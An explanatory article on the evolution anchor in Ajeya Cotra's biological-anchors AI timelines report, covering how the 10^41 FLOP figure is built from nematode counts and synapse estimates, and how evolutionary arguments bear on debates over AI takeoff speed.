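# Evolution as a Compute Estimate in AI Forecasting: The Evolution Anchor and Its Effect on Takeoff Arguments

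## The forecasting question and the terms it uses

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first animals with neurons appeared, about 10^41 arithmetic operations. Forecasters of artificial intelligence use it as a rough ceiling. Natural selection produced human intelligence with that much computation, so a computing project with the same amount could perhaps do so too. The figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Evolution also figures in a separate argument about how abruptly AI will advance, and the estimate has some bearing on that argument.

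Most of the computation in the 10^41 estimate comes from worms or similar creatures. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over evolutionary history had about the computing power of a nematode, a tiny roundworm, because small animals are so numerous that their nervous systems together rival those of large-brained animals. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), was amazed that anyone had calculated the number.

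The estimate addresses a gap in older forecasts. Cotra told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that in the 1990s, people such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the human brain and then projected when a machine that matched it would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. But a computer fast enough to run a mind also needs the right program, and finding that program takes computation too, possibly far more than running it. Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation the search would need, and natural selection is the only search known to have produced a human mind.

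In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that even if human brains reason in ways no present-day method can match, a project that could re-run the whole history of natural selection ought to find those ways again. He therefore considered the evolution figure very conservative, and even so it gave roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2100. The title of his follow-up essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, fairly describes the purpose of the evolution anchor. But the argument requires the re-run to be complete, and neurons are only part of what evolution had to work with.

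Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a good case for at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, because the answer would affect how it spent its money. Cotra told Filan that with such a case, the foundation could spend more on AI risk and be more opinionated about how, since it could guess which companies and kinds of system would matter. If no plausible story had put transformative AI within 30 years, slow investments such as work with high school students would have looked better.

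### Counting computation

A FLOP (short for "floating-point operation", after the format in which computers store numbers with a decimal point) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ in the same way as miles and miles per hour. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is a rate, 10^15 FLOP/s. It comes from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who reasoned that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that rate adds up to 10^24 FLOP.

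An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The evolution figure of 10^41 is seventeen orders of magnitude larger than the 10^24 for a single human upbringing, so an error of a factor of two or three in an input makes little difference to the comparison.

Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters, over many examples or attempts. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes, which is usually far more than the finished system uses in an hour. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, more than any other system of 2019. A supercomputer running at 10^17 FLOP/s would perform that many in about twelve days. The same machine would need about 3 × 10^16 years to perform 10^41 FLOP, roughly two million times the age of the universe.

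Algorithms improve, so the same number of FLOP achieves more each year. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the operations a project performs by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. The research group Epoch AI calls the operations performed "physical FLOP" in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. A project that performs 10^26 FLOP with algorithms a hundred times as efficient as those of 2020 has 10^28 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. Growth rates multiply in the same way. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander cites Epoch AI's estimates that the compute available for training grows 3.6-fold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows nearly elevenfold.

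### Transformative AI and takeoff

Cotra defines transformative AI as software with at least as large an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution had. She measures that impact by economic growth, setting the threshold at ten times today's rate. An economy that now doubles about every 25 years would then double about every two and a half. She told Filan that she deliberately left out whether the software is one program or many, and whether it has feelings or can love, because people get stuck on such questions.

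It is hard to count the FLOP needed to produce an effect, however, and the calculation needs a model to train. Cotra therefore uses a narrower stand-in, a "transformative model", meaning a single trained model that would have this effect if many copies of it were put to work. It might be a virtual professional who does any remote job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person, or an automated scientist. She expects that an actual transformative model could be somewhat worse than a human at some tasks and far better at others.

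Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to get there, and a collection of specialised systems might have the same effect sooner. Epoch AI, in a 2022 guide to the report, suggests treating the estimated date for training such a model as a soft upper bound, meaning that the true date is probably no later, though this is not proven. The estimate could also be too early, because a project could have enough computing power but lack the data or simulated environments it needs for training.

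Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative or superhuman abilities. In a later report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Tom Davidson measures it from the point where AI can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it can perform practically all of them. He concedes that the 20 percent threshold is fairly arbitrary. The length of takeoff is then roughly the distance between the two points divided by the speed of progress. If getting from the first point to the second takes 10,000 times more effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years.

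### A requirement and a budget

Cotra argues that it is hard to forecast AI by plotting its past capabilities and extending the line, because people don't agree on how to measure those capabilities. She had heard some people estimate that AI had automated 0.1 percent of jobs and conclude that the goal was a thousand years away. Others listed vision, hearing, motor control and language as already achieved, and concluded that it was a couple of years away. Computation has an agreed unit, FLOP, so she split the timing question into how many FLOP the goal would require and how many would be available.

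The requirement is the compute it would have taken to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, given a few years of effort to make them work. The year is only a fixed reference point, and nobody could have paid for that much compute at the time. Cotra expressed her uncertainty about the number as a probability distribution spanning about 22 orders of magnitude.

The budget is what the best-funded project could afford in each later year. It rises as hardware gets cheaper, algorithms improve, and companies or governments become willing to spend more. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has. If prices fell a thousandfold and algorithms became a thousand times as efficient, the same computation would cost ten billion dollars.

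To get a date, Cotra converts the budget for a given year into FLOP at 2020 efficiency and finds the share of the requirement distribution that lies below it. That share is roughly the probability that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by that year. She uses affordability as a proxy for arrival. The two might not coincide, for all the reasons above, but the proxy gives a year, which her employer wanted.

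### The six anchors

Estimating the compute requirement is much the harder half of the forecast. Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, and tried to estimate how much went into producing it. That amount depends on what counts as the brain's training, so she worked through six candidates, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts only the computation a person's brain does while growing up. If machines learned as efficiently as children do, training would need roughly 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought machines were far less efficient, since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had read about a hundred times as much as a person could in 32 years. She put the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. It rose to about 10^28 after she lowered the probability of amounts of compute so cheap that some company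 would surely have succeeded with them already.

The evolution anchor is the largest estimate and covers all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Treating it as the best guide assumes that human engineers start from something as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells and search for a mind about as inefficiently as natural selection did.

Three neural network anchors lie in between and carry most of the weight. For these Cotra assumed a model with about ten times the brain's computing power and the same general design as the neural networks of 2020, and then estimated its training from measured trends:

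training compute = F × H × D

F is the FLOP that the model performs per second of experience. D is the number of examples it must learn from, which grows a little more slowly than its number of parameters. H, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell from feedback whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for founding a company.

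The formula can be applied to a model Cotra imagined, which has brainpower between a bee's and a mouse's and is trained to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. If F is 10^11, H is an hour (3,600 seconds) and D is about 6 × 10^10, training takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices.

Cotra did not know the horizon length H for a transformative model to within a factor of a billion, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. The short-horizon anchor covers one second to about 17 minutes, the medium-horizon anchor runs from there to about 12 days, and the long-horizon anchor goes up to 32 years. A horizon of years could make sense if a transformative model needs the human ability to learn new skills. Evolution shaped that ability over whole generations, and it may take a comparable stretch of experience to tell which of two similar models has more of it.

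The genome anchor keeps those long horizons and the brain-like computing power but assumes 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, instead of about 3 × 10^14. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build brains rather than among brains directly. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design something similar.

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
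|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | about 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | about 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | about 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | about 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | about 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | about 10^41 | 10% |
| All six too low | higher still | 10% |

These are Cotra's own figures, which some later accounts misreport. Epoch AI's guide swaps the short- and long-horizon weights, and Alexander's 2026 retrospective puts the evolution anchor at 10^45, four orders of magnitude too high. Cotra chose the weights by judgement, which she described to Filan as the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of her critics criticised them. She had also tried weighting every anchor equally, which changed the odds for the next five or ten years substantially but the median date only slightly.

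Combined with the budget, the table gives a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had, and Alexander now thinks that estimate was about twenty years too late. On the report's first page, Cotra calls it a work in progress that does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In the post releasing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as "very much in flux". She also asked people not to post the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because they might well contain errors.

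## Two uses of evolution: how fast intelligence rose and how much computation it took

Forecasters can draw on two facts about evolution. Human abilities rose quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, which may suggest that AI abilities will also rise abruptly at some point. Natural selection also needed a finite amount of computation to produce those abilities, which may suggest how much an AI project would need. The first fact is relevant to the shape of takeoff and the second to its date, so forecasters who use evolution have to decide early which of these they want it to help predict.

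### The hominin argument

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would arrive. One of Yudkowsky's posts, *Surprised by Brains* (2008), is a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have watched the universe up to the appearance of the first hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). The Believer predicts that brains with language will soon design complex machines a thousand times faster than natural selection does. The Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this, and that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with the hominins and so should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic's objections sound sensible but turned out to be wrong.

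When a commenter objected that this was a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed and said he wanted readers to appreciate how absurd the truth would have sounded beforehand. A commenter on Hanson's side of the debate pointed out that useful genes rarely cross between species, so chimpanzees could not acquire the ones that hominins had evolved. People, however, often copy each other's inventions. If AI projects do the same, one project could make a sudden advance without getting far ahead of the rest.

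Five years later Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, worked the idea up into something closer to an argument. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Hominin abilities kept rising for millions of years, with no sign that each improvement took much longer than the last.
2. Natural selection worked in the same way throughout, so the record tells us something about how hard the problem is.
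3. The rise did not require enormously larger brains.
4. Engineers will not find it harder than natural selection did to improve a mind.
5. An AI can improve its own design, which no hominin could do.
6. Therefore AI abilities will at some point rise very fast.

The fossil evidence that intelligence rose steadily is thin. *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* 1.8 million years after that, whereas steeply diminishing returns should have made the second interval much longer than the first. But this comparison assumes that intelligence gains were equal across the two intervals, which nobody knows, because the species names only mark convenient points in the fossil record. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and relies instead on throat shapes, tools, campfires and a chart of brain sizes, which he thinks show a linear or slightly accelerating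 trend. He also argues that if returns had diminished, other species would have nearly caught up with us, just as millions of species are poisonous and none dominates that niche. Neanderthals are a possible counterexample, since they were close competitors and may have had larger brains than modern humans.

Selection on brains probably also grew stronger over time, as competition between hominins came to depend more on cleverness. In that case the later improvements might have been harder to find, and arrived quickly only because there was more selection behind them. Yudkowsky limits how far this can go with two standard results from population genetics. If a mutation raises the fitness of its bearers by a fraction s, and the population has N members, then

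chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

time to spread ≈ 2 ln(N) / s generations

A mutation with a 3 percent fitness advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. If the typical advantage had shrunk a thousandfold, spreading would have taken 22 million years, several times longer than hominins have existed. So the payoff from single improvements can't have fallen very far. This is the strongest part of the argument, but it concerns gains in fitness, which may not track gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed even slightly cleverer, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring.

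Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better organisation, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work on 19 percent, and extra thinking had brought little benefit, the brain would have shrunk and the body would have used the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead, so better organisation must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky admits that this argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

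The premise about engineers is close to the reasoning behind the evolution anchor, since both treat what natural selection needed as an upper limit on what people will need. Unlike natural selection, engineers can plan ahead. For example, freely rotating wheels are efficient, but they have evolved only a few times because the intermediate forms are hard to evolve.

An upper bound on the difficulty of building intelligence doesn't determine how quickly progress happens within that bound, however. Engineers might take 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and 90 more to match *Homo sapiens*, and find both steps far easier than natural selection did. Yudkowsky grants that this is possible but would be astonished by it, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture and human intelligence is only a small addition to it. He would be less astonished if engineers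 had matched *Homo erectus* by a method quite unlike a brain, as they did with chess. Language models, which learn mostly from text, are much closer to that case than to a rebuilt *Homo erectus*.

The argument depends heavily on the premise about self-improvement, which evolution does little to support. Natural selection changed hominin brains, but being cleverer did not let a hominin redesign its own neurons. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI either is too weak to improve itself and stalls, or becomes able to improve itself and then does so faster as it grows more capable. The fossil record supports this only indirectly, since it shows no sign that increasing intelligence gets much harder near the human level.

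They may also reflect a gain that can't be repeated. Perhaps humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly because language let them accumulate knowledge, and a civilisation gains more from starting to accumulate knowledge than from later accumulating much more of it. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, and his best answer is that if speech had already brought most of the gains, it is hard to see why the printing press brought so many more.

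### What natural selection was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the most influential reply in a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. He accepts that human abilities rose abruptly but disputes the conclusion drawn from this. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at designing technology, doing science and building up a culture because these skills add very little to their survival and reproduction, so selection hardly favoured them. There may well have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these skills. Once the skills mattered more for survival and reproduction, they improved quickly.

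Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection could have failed to favor something so valuable. It cannot select traits for benefits that will only appear in a hundred generations. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, whatever happens to features that nobody is trying to improve.

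According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be the fastest economic change in history. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* (2018) raised an early objection to Christiano. Natural selection changes designs in small steps. If those steps produced a rapid rise in intelligence, some sequences of small changes must bring large gains, and a search aimed directly at intelligence would be more likely to find them. On this view, the hominin record is weak evidence for abrupt progress whatever selection was favouring. A commenter replied that if selection for intelligence began late, steady progress from then on would produce the same record,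 and would be fast only by evolution's slow standards. With only one case, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave a more thorough critique in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He broke Christiano's reply into two claims. He put roughly 50 percent on the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30 percent on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

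To assess the claim about animals, Ngo considered why no other species has anything like human culture. He gave a 45 percent probability to the explanation that best fits Christiano's view, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners risk being deceived. But animals do behave altruistically in other ways, often starting with their relatives, and language could have started the same way.

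He put another 40 percent on the possibility that culture isn't very useful until a species is nearly human in other respects. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest that the value of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill survives about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95 percent it survives about twenty, and at 99 percent about a hundred. So a modest improvement in memory or attention could make culture far more valuable, even if selection had favoured culture all along. He put the remaining 15 percent on the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for a species without the other human abilities.

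Ngo's doubts about AI developers have some support in the field's history.

People too can overlook something simple and powerful. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised them. Developers also select for usefulness only indirectly. They train a system on something they can measure, such as next-word prediction for GPT-3, and hope that the skill generalises. And if a new idea helps more when more computing power is available, finding it later causes a bigger jump.

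The replies to Ngo mostly defended Christiano. One commenter argued that the target of selection matters and the selector's skill does not. In the commenter's analogy, someone who takes up abstract algebra after years of studying physics will learn it unusually fast. A plot of their algebra ability alone would show a sudden leap, because until then they had been trying to learn physics. By the same reasoning, even a clumsy developer who keeps selecting for usefulness should get fairly steady gains in usefulness.

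Another commenter multiplied Ngo's two probabilities, got 15 percent for Christiano's reply, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. This led to a disagreement about which side the chimpanzee question helped. If a simple change would transform chimpanzees, natural selection may have missed it for lack of pressure, as Christiano holds. Or simple changes with huge effects may be common, and AI developers will run into one, as Yudkowsky would expect. Ngo answered that, this far into the argument, there was little room left to change anyone's mind about the original question. That seems right, since the hominin record is one case that both sides can explain, and a forecaster's view of takeoff will have to rest mainly on evidence about AI. The same applies to a later version of the argument, the "sharp left turn", which Pope rejects in *Evolution provides no evidence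 for the sharp left turn*.

### Evolution as proof and as cost

Other writers have used evolution simply to show that intelligence is achievable, some of them long before the 2008 debate. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

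Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that the appeal to evolution combines two arguments. The first is that a blind process solved the problem, so it can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. This argument needs a separate reason for confidence in engineers, and enough of that confidence would make the appeal to evolution unnecessary. The second is that engineers could run an evolutionary search on fast enough computers and get similar results. Both arguments assume that the evolution of intelligence on Earth was not a rare accident. This is hard to check because any species able to ask the question must itself have evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was. The second argument also depends on how much computation the search would take, which one can try to estimate.

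Shulman and Bostrom counted only nervous systems. They left out the world's some 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms because computers run on electricity, so an AI project doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They counted neurons instead of animals because testing how well a simulated animal does requires running its brain. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, the total is 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals. They then supposed that this population of 10^25 neurons had existed for a billion years, and that a computer had to simulate the whole period in one year.

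The computation required depends on how detailed the simulation of each neuron must be. The table shows the inputs to the estimate. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, and this figure is used to convert the computation per second into a total.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating neurons in groups | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
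| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental, with each neuron in many parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, sustained for a year. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end is a thousand times lower than the stated inputs allow. Applying the reduction for abstract models twice would give 10^31, but the paper doesn't show this step. Bostrom repeated the range in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought it to a much wider audience.

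The published range for the total is about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's 10^41 is about 300 times above the bottom and 30 billion times below the top. Once the bottom is corrected, her figure falls just below the range, at about a third of the new minimum, so it roughly matches the 2012 calculation with the neuron model that needs the least computation. If a simulation needs the simple neuron model at 1,000 FLOP/s, the total would be about 3,000 times higher than Cotra's.

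In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring the fastest supercomputer almost exactly to 10^31 FLOP/s, the bottom of the published range. Their conclusion therefore barely holds at that point, though it holds comfortably for the corrected range.

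They thought an engineer would need less computation than evolution used. Much of natural selection goes into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it often selects against intelligence because big brains need a lot of energy and mature slowly. An engineering project could avoid all this. Shulman and Bostrom said the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With that much uncertainty, the computation needed to re-run evolution could be feasible or far out of reach, and they did not try to turn the estimate into a date.

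### Whether one use replaced the other

Arguments from the speed of human evolution and from the computation evolution used developed over the same period, rather than one replacing the other. In 2004, Eric Baum estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures had ever lived, to argue that evolution could not have found intelligence by brute force. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, discussed the computing resources of evolution in 2008, the year of *Surprised by Brains*, and judged them far out of reach without some adjustment for efficiency. The 2012 estimate of evolution's computation came out a year before Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the hominin argument, and Ngo was still debating that argument in 2020, the year of Cotra's report.

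The same people did not change their minds, either. Yudkowsky cites Shulman and Bostrom on selection effects, yet in the same work he calls it "entirely pointless" to predict AI by extrapolating computing power. He argues that better algorithms keep changing what a given computer can do, so there is no fixed threshold to cross. Cotra partly answers this by fixing a base year for algorithms, but Yudkowsky objects to the whole approach. Christiano rejected the inference from how fast intelligence rose, and he did not need an estimate of evolution's total computation to do so.

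A forecaster can accept both arguments, or neither, because one concerns how fast intelligence rose and the other how much computation it took. In Shulman and Bostrom's count, humans before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 of the world's 10^25 neurons, so the total would be about the same if hominins had taken ten times as long to become intelligent, or had done so almost instantly.

Cotra's report did change how the compute estimate was used. In 2012 the estimate was a very wide range with an unknown discount, and it supported little more than the conclusion that a straightforward re-run of evolution was out of reach. Cotra gave it a probability weight and compared it with a growing compute budget to get a date. Performing 10^41 FLOP in one year would take about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, which is still 17 orders of magnitude beyond the K computer. But her budget depends on more than cheaper hardware,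 so a computation that in 2012 looked unreachable for a century could enter a forecast for this century.

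## Adding up the computation of all nervous systems

Cotra multiplied three numbers: the time since animals first had neurons, the number of animals alive at a typical moment, and the computation performed by a typical animal's nervous system, in FLOP/s.

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Multiplying the second and third numbers gives 10^25 FLOP/s, the combined rate of all nervous systems on Earth. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about two seconds of computation at that rate. Google's PaLM, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would need a quarter of a second. The total computation over evolution would be enough to train GPT-4 about 5 × 10^15 times.

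Some later accounts get the total wrong. Alexander's retrospective gives 10^45, and *Moore's Law*, a wiki page that reproduces text from Astral Codex Ten, gives 10^43. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) also lists 10^45, but that is a separate estimate by Ege Erdil that starts from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun.

### Time and population

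Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei). According to timetree.org, this happened about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded down to 10^16. A few lines later she calls the same period about a billion years, which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. The slip changes the total by a factor of three at most, and time is by far the most certain of the three inputs.

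The population figure is much rougher. It comes from Reducing Suffering's *how many wild animals are there*, where Brian Tomasik puts the number of nematodes alive today at 10^20 to 10^22 and calls his figures "amateur estimates". Cotra took the middle of that range and assumed that tiny animals had been about as numerous throughout their history.

Field studies suggest that Cotra's figure of 10^21 nematodes is about right for the present day, though nobody has comparable samples from 400 million years ago. *How many neurons are there?*, a post on Eukaryote Writes Blog that Christiano had commissioned earlier, starts from soil samples at 12 sites around the world, which held an average of 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil. The post doubles that to allow for worms deeper than ten centimetres, which gives 3 × 10^20 in the world's soil, and adds another 9 × 10^19 from surveys of the ocean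 floor. Its high estimate works out at about 2.5 × 10^21 worms, so its range includes Cotra's figure.

### Giving a nervous system a rate in FLOP/s

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so a brain has no FLOP/s in the sense that a chip does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

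His main method follows the signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends a spike of voltage to its synapses, the junctions where it influences other neurons. The rate is then

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumed that each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Many older estimates assumed about 100, but spikes use a lot of energy, and the brain's energy supply suggests an average below one. The simplest estimate for the computation per spike at each synapse is one FLOP, because a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, which a computer can represent with one addition. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the timing of the voltage change or other details matter. Multiplying the three ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

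Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and put less than a 10 percent chance on needing more than 10^21. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. Other methods constrain the number only loosely. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled that up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Anders Sandberg used the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information to calculate that a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second.

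Cotra explains her estimate for the worm only in a footnote, which gives *C. elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long, about 7,500 synapses. At one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, that is 7,500 FLOP/s, which she rounds to 10^4. Carlsmith's full ranges would give anything from 750 to 750,000 FLOP/s. His central figure for humans is equivalent to 1–10 FLOP/s per synapse, which would give the worm 7,500 to 75,000 FLOP/s. Her figure is therefore near the low end of what her own human estimate implies.

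Scaling by neuron count gives a much higher figure. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so 10^15 FLOP/s is 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* would need 3 million FLOP/s, 300 times Cotra's figure. The results differ because a worm's neuron has about 25 synapses and a human's has 1,000 to 10,000.

Synapses are the better basis for an estimate if most of the computation happens there, which may be true of people but not of worms. A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith cites 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron for integrate-and-fire models, which add up incoming signals until they reach a threshold. The figure is that high because the simulation updates every neuron each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. For a human brain this adds around 10^15 FLOP/s, well within his range. For the worm it adds 1.5 to 4 million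 FLOP/s, more than the highest estimate for its synapses.

Biologists have had a map of the connections in *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. With such a simulation, researchers could measure directly how much compute it uses. Without one, the worm's FLOP/s is the weakest of the three inputs.

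### Why small animals dominate the sum

By Cotra's estimates, one human brain does as much computation as 10^11 nematodes. There are also roughly 10^11 nematodes for every person alive, so the two populations now do similar amounts of computation in total, with 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s for humans and 10^25 FLOP/s for nematodes.

Human brains account for very little of the evolutionary total. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of fewer than 10^18 human neurons before agriculture implies a population of fewer than ten million. Their brains would have done at most a thousandth as much computation as the nervous systems of worms. Humans have also existed for only a tiny part of the 600 million years covered by the estimate. About 107 billion people have ever lived, according to Eukaryote Writes Blog. If they lived for 30 years on average, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolutionary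 total.

Fish may rival nematodes in total computation. The same post puts nematodes at 1.2 to 7.7 × 10^23 neurons, small land arthropods (mostly mites and insect-like springtails) at 1 to 2 × 10^23, and fish at 0.4 to 1.4 × 10^23. But fish neurons may well have more synapses than nematode neurons. If each fish neuron has 1,000 synapses, the low end of the human range, and each synapse accounts for one FLOP per second, fish alone would do 4 to 14 times as much computation as Cotra assumed for all animals.

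The number of fish is uncertain too. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* uses an estimate of 10^15 from Bar-On and colleagues. If each fish had the 5 million neurons of a zebrafish, fish would do about half as much computation as Cotra's worms. Worms therefore make up most animals and probably have most of the neurons, but it is less clear that they do most of the computation.

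### How far the total could move

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Cotra's values.

| Change | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| 600 million years, without rounding down | 2 × 10^41 |
| A billion years | 3 × 10^41 |
| 10^20 animals | 10^40 |
| 10^22 animals | 10^42 |
| Worm at 750 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^39 |
| Worm at 750,000 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^42 |
| Integrate-and-fire model of each worm neuron | 2 to 4 × 10^43 |
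| Hodgkin-Huxley model of each worm neuron | 4 × 10^45 |

The neuron models affect the estimate most. Hodgkin-Huxley, at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, probably includes much detail that doesn't affect the worm's behavior. Even without these models, the estimate ranges from about 8 × 10^38 FLOP, with every input at its lowest value in the table, to about 2 × 10^44 FLOP, with every input at its highest.

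All three inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much. On a logarithmic scale, time is uncertain by about a quarter of an order of magnitude either way, population by one, and the worm's FLOP/s by one and a half. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

√(0.25² + 1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 orders of magnitude

either way, around a midpoint of 4 × 10^41. This gives a plausible range of about 6 × 10^39 to 3 × 10^43 FLOP. Cotra's figure is inside it, somewhat below the middle. But these are errors in the computation of nervous systems alone, and re-running evolution would have other costs. Ahuja and Schmidt complain that some of the inputs range over many orders of magnitude, and Cotra wrote that she had not investigated them very thoroughly and that more research could easily improve them.

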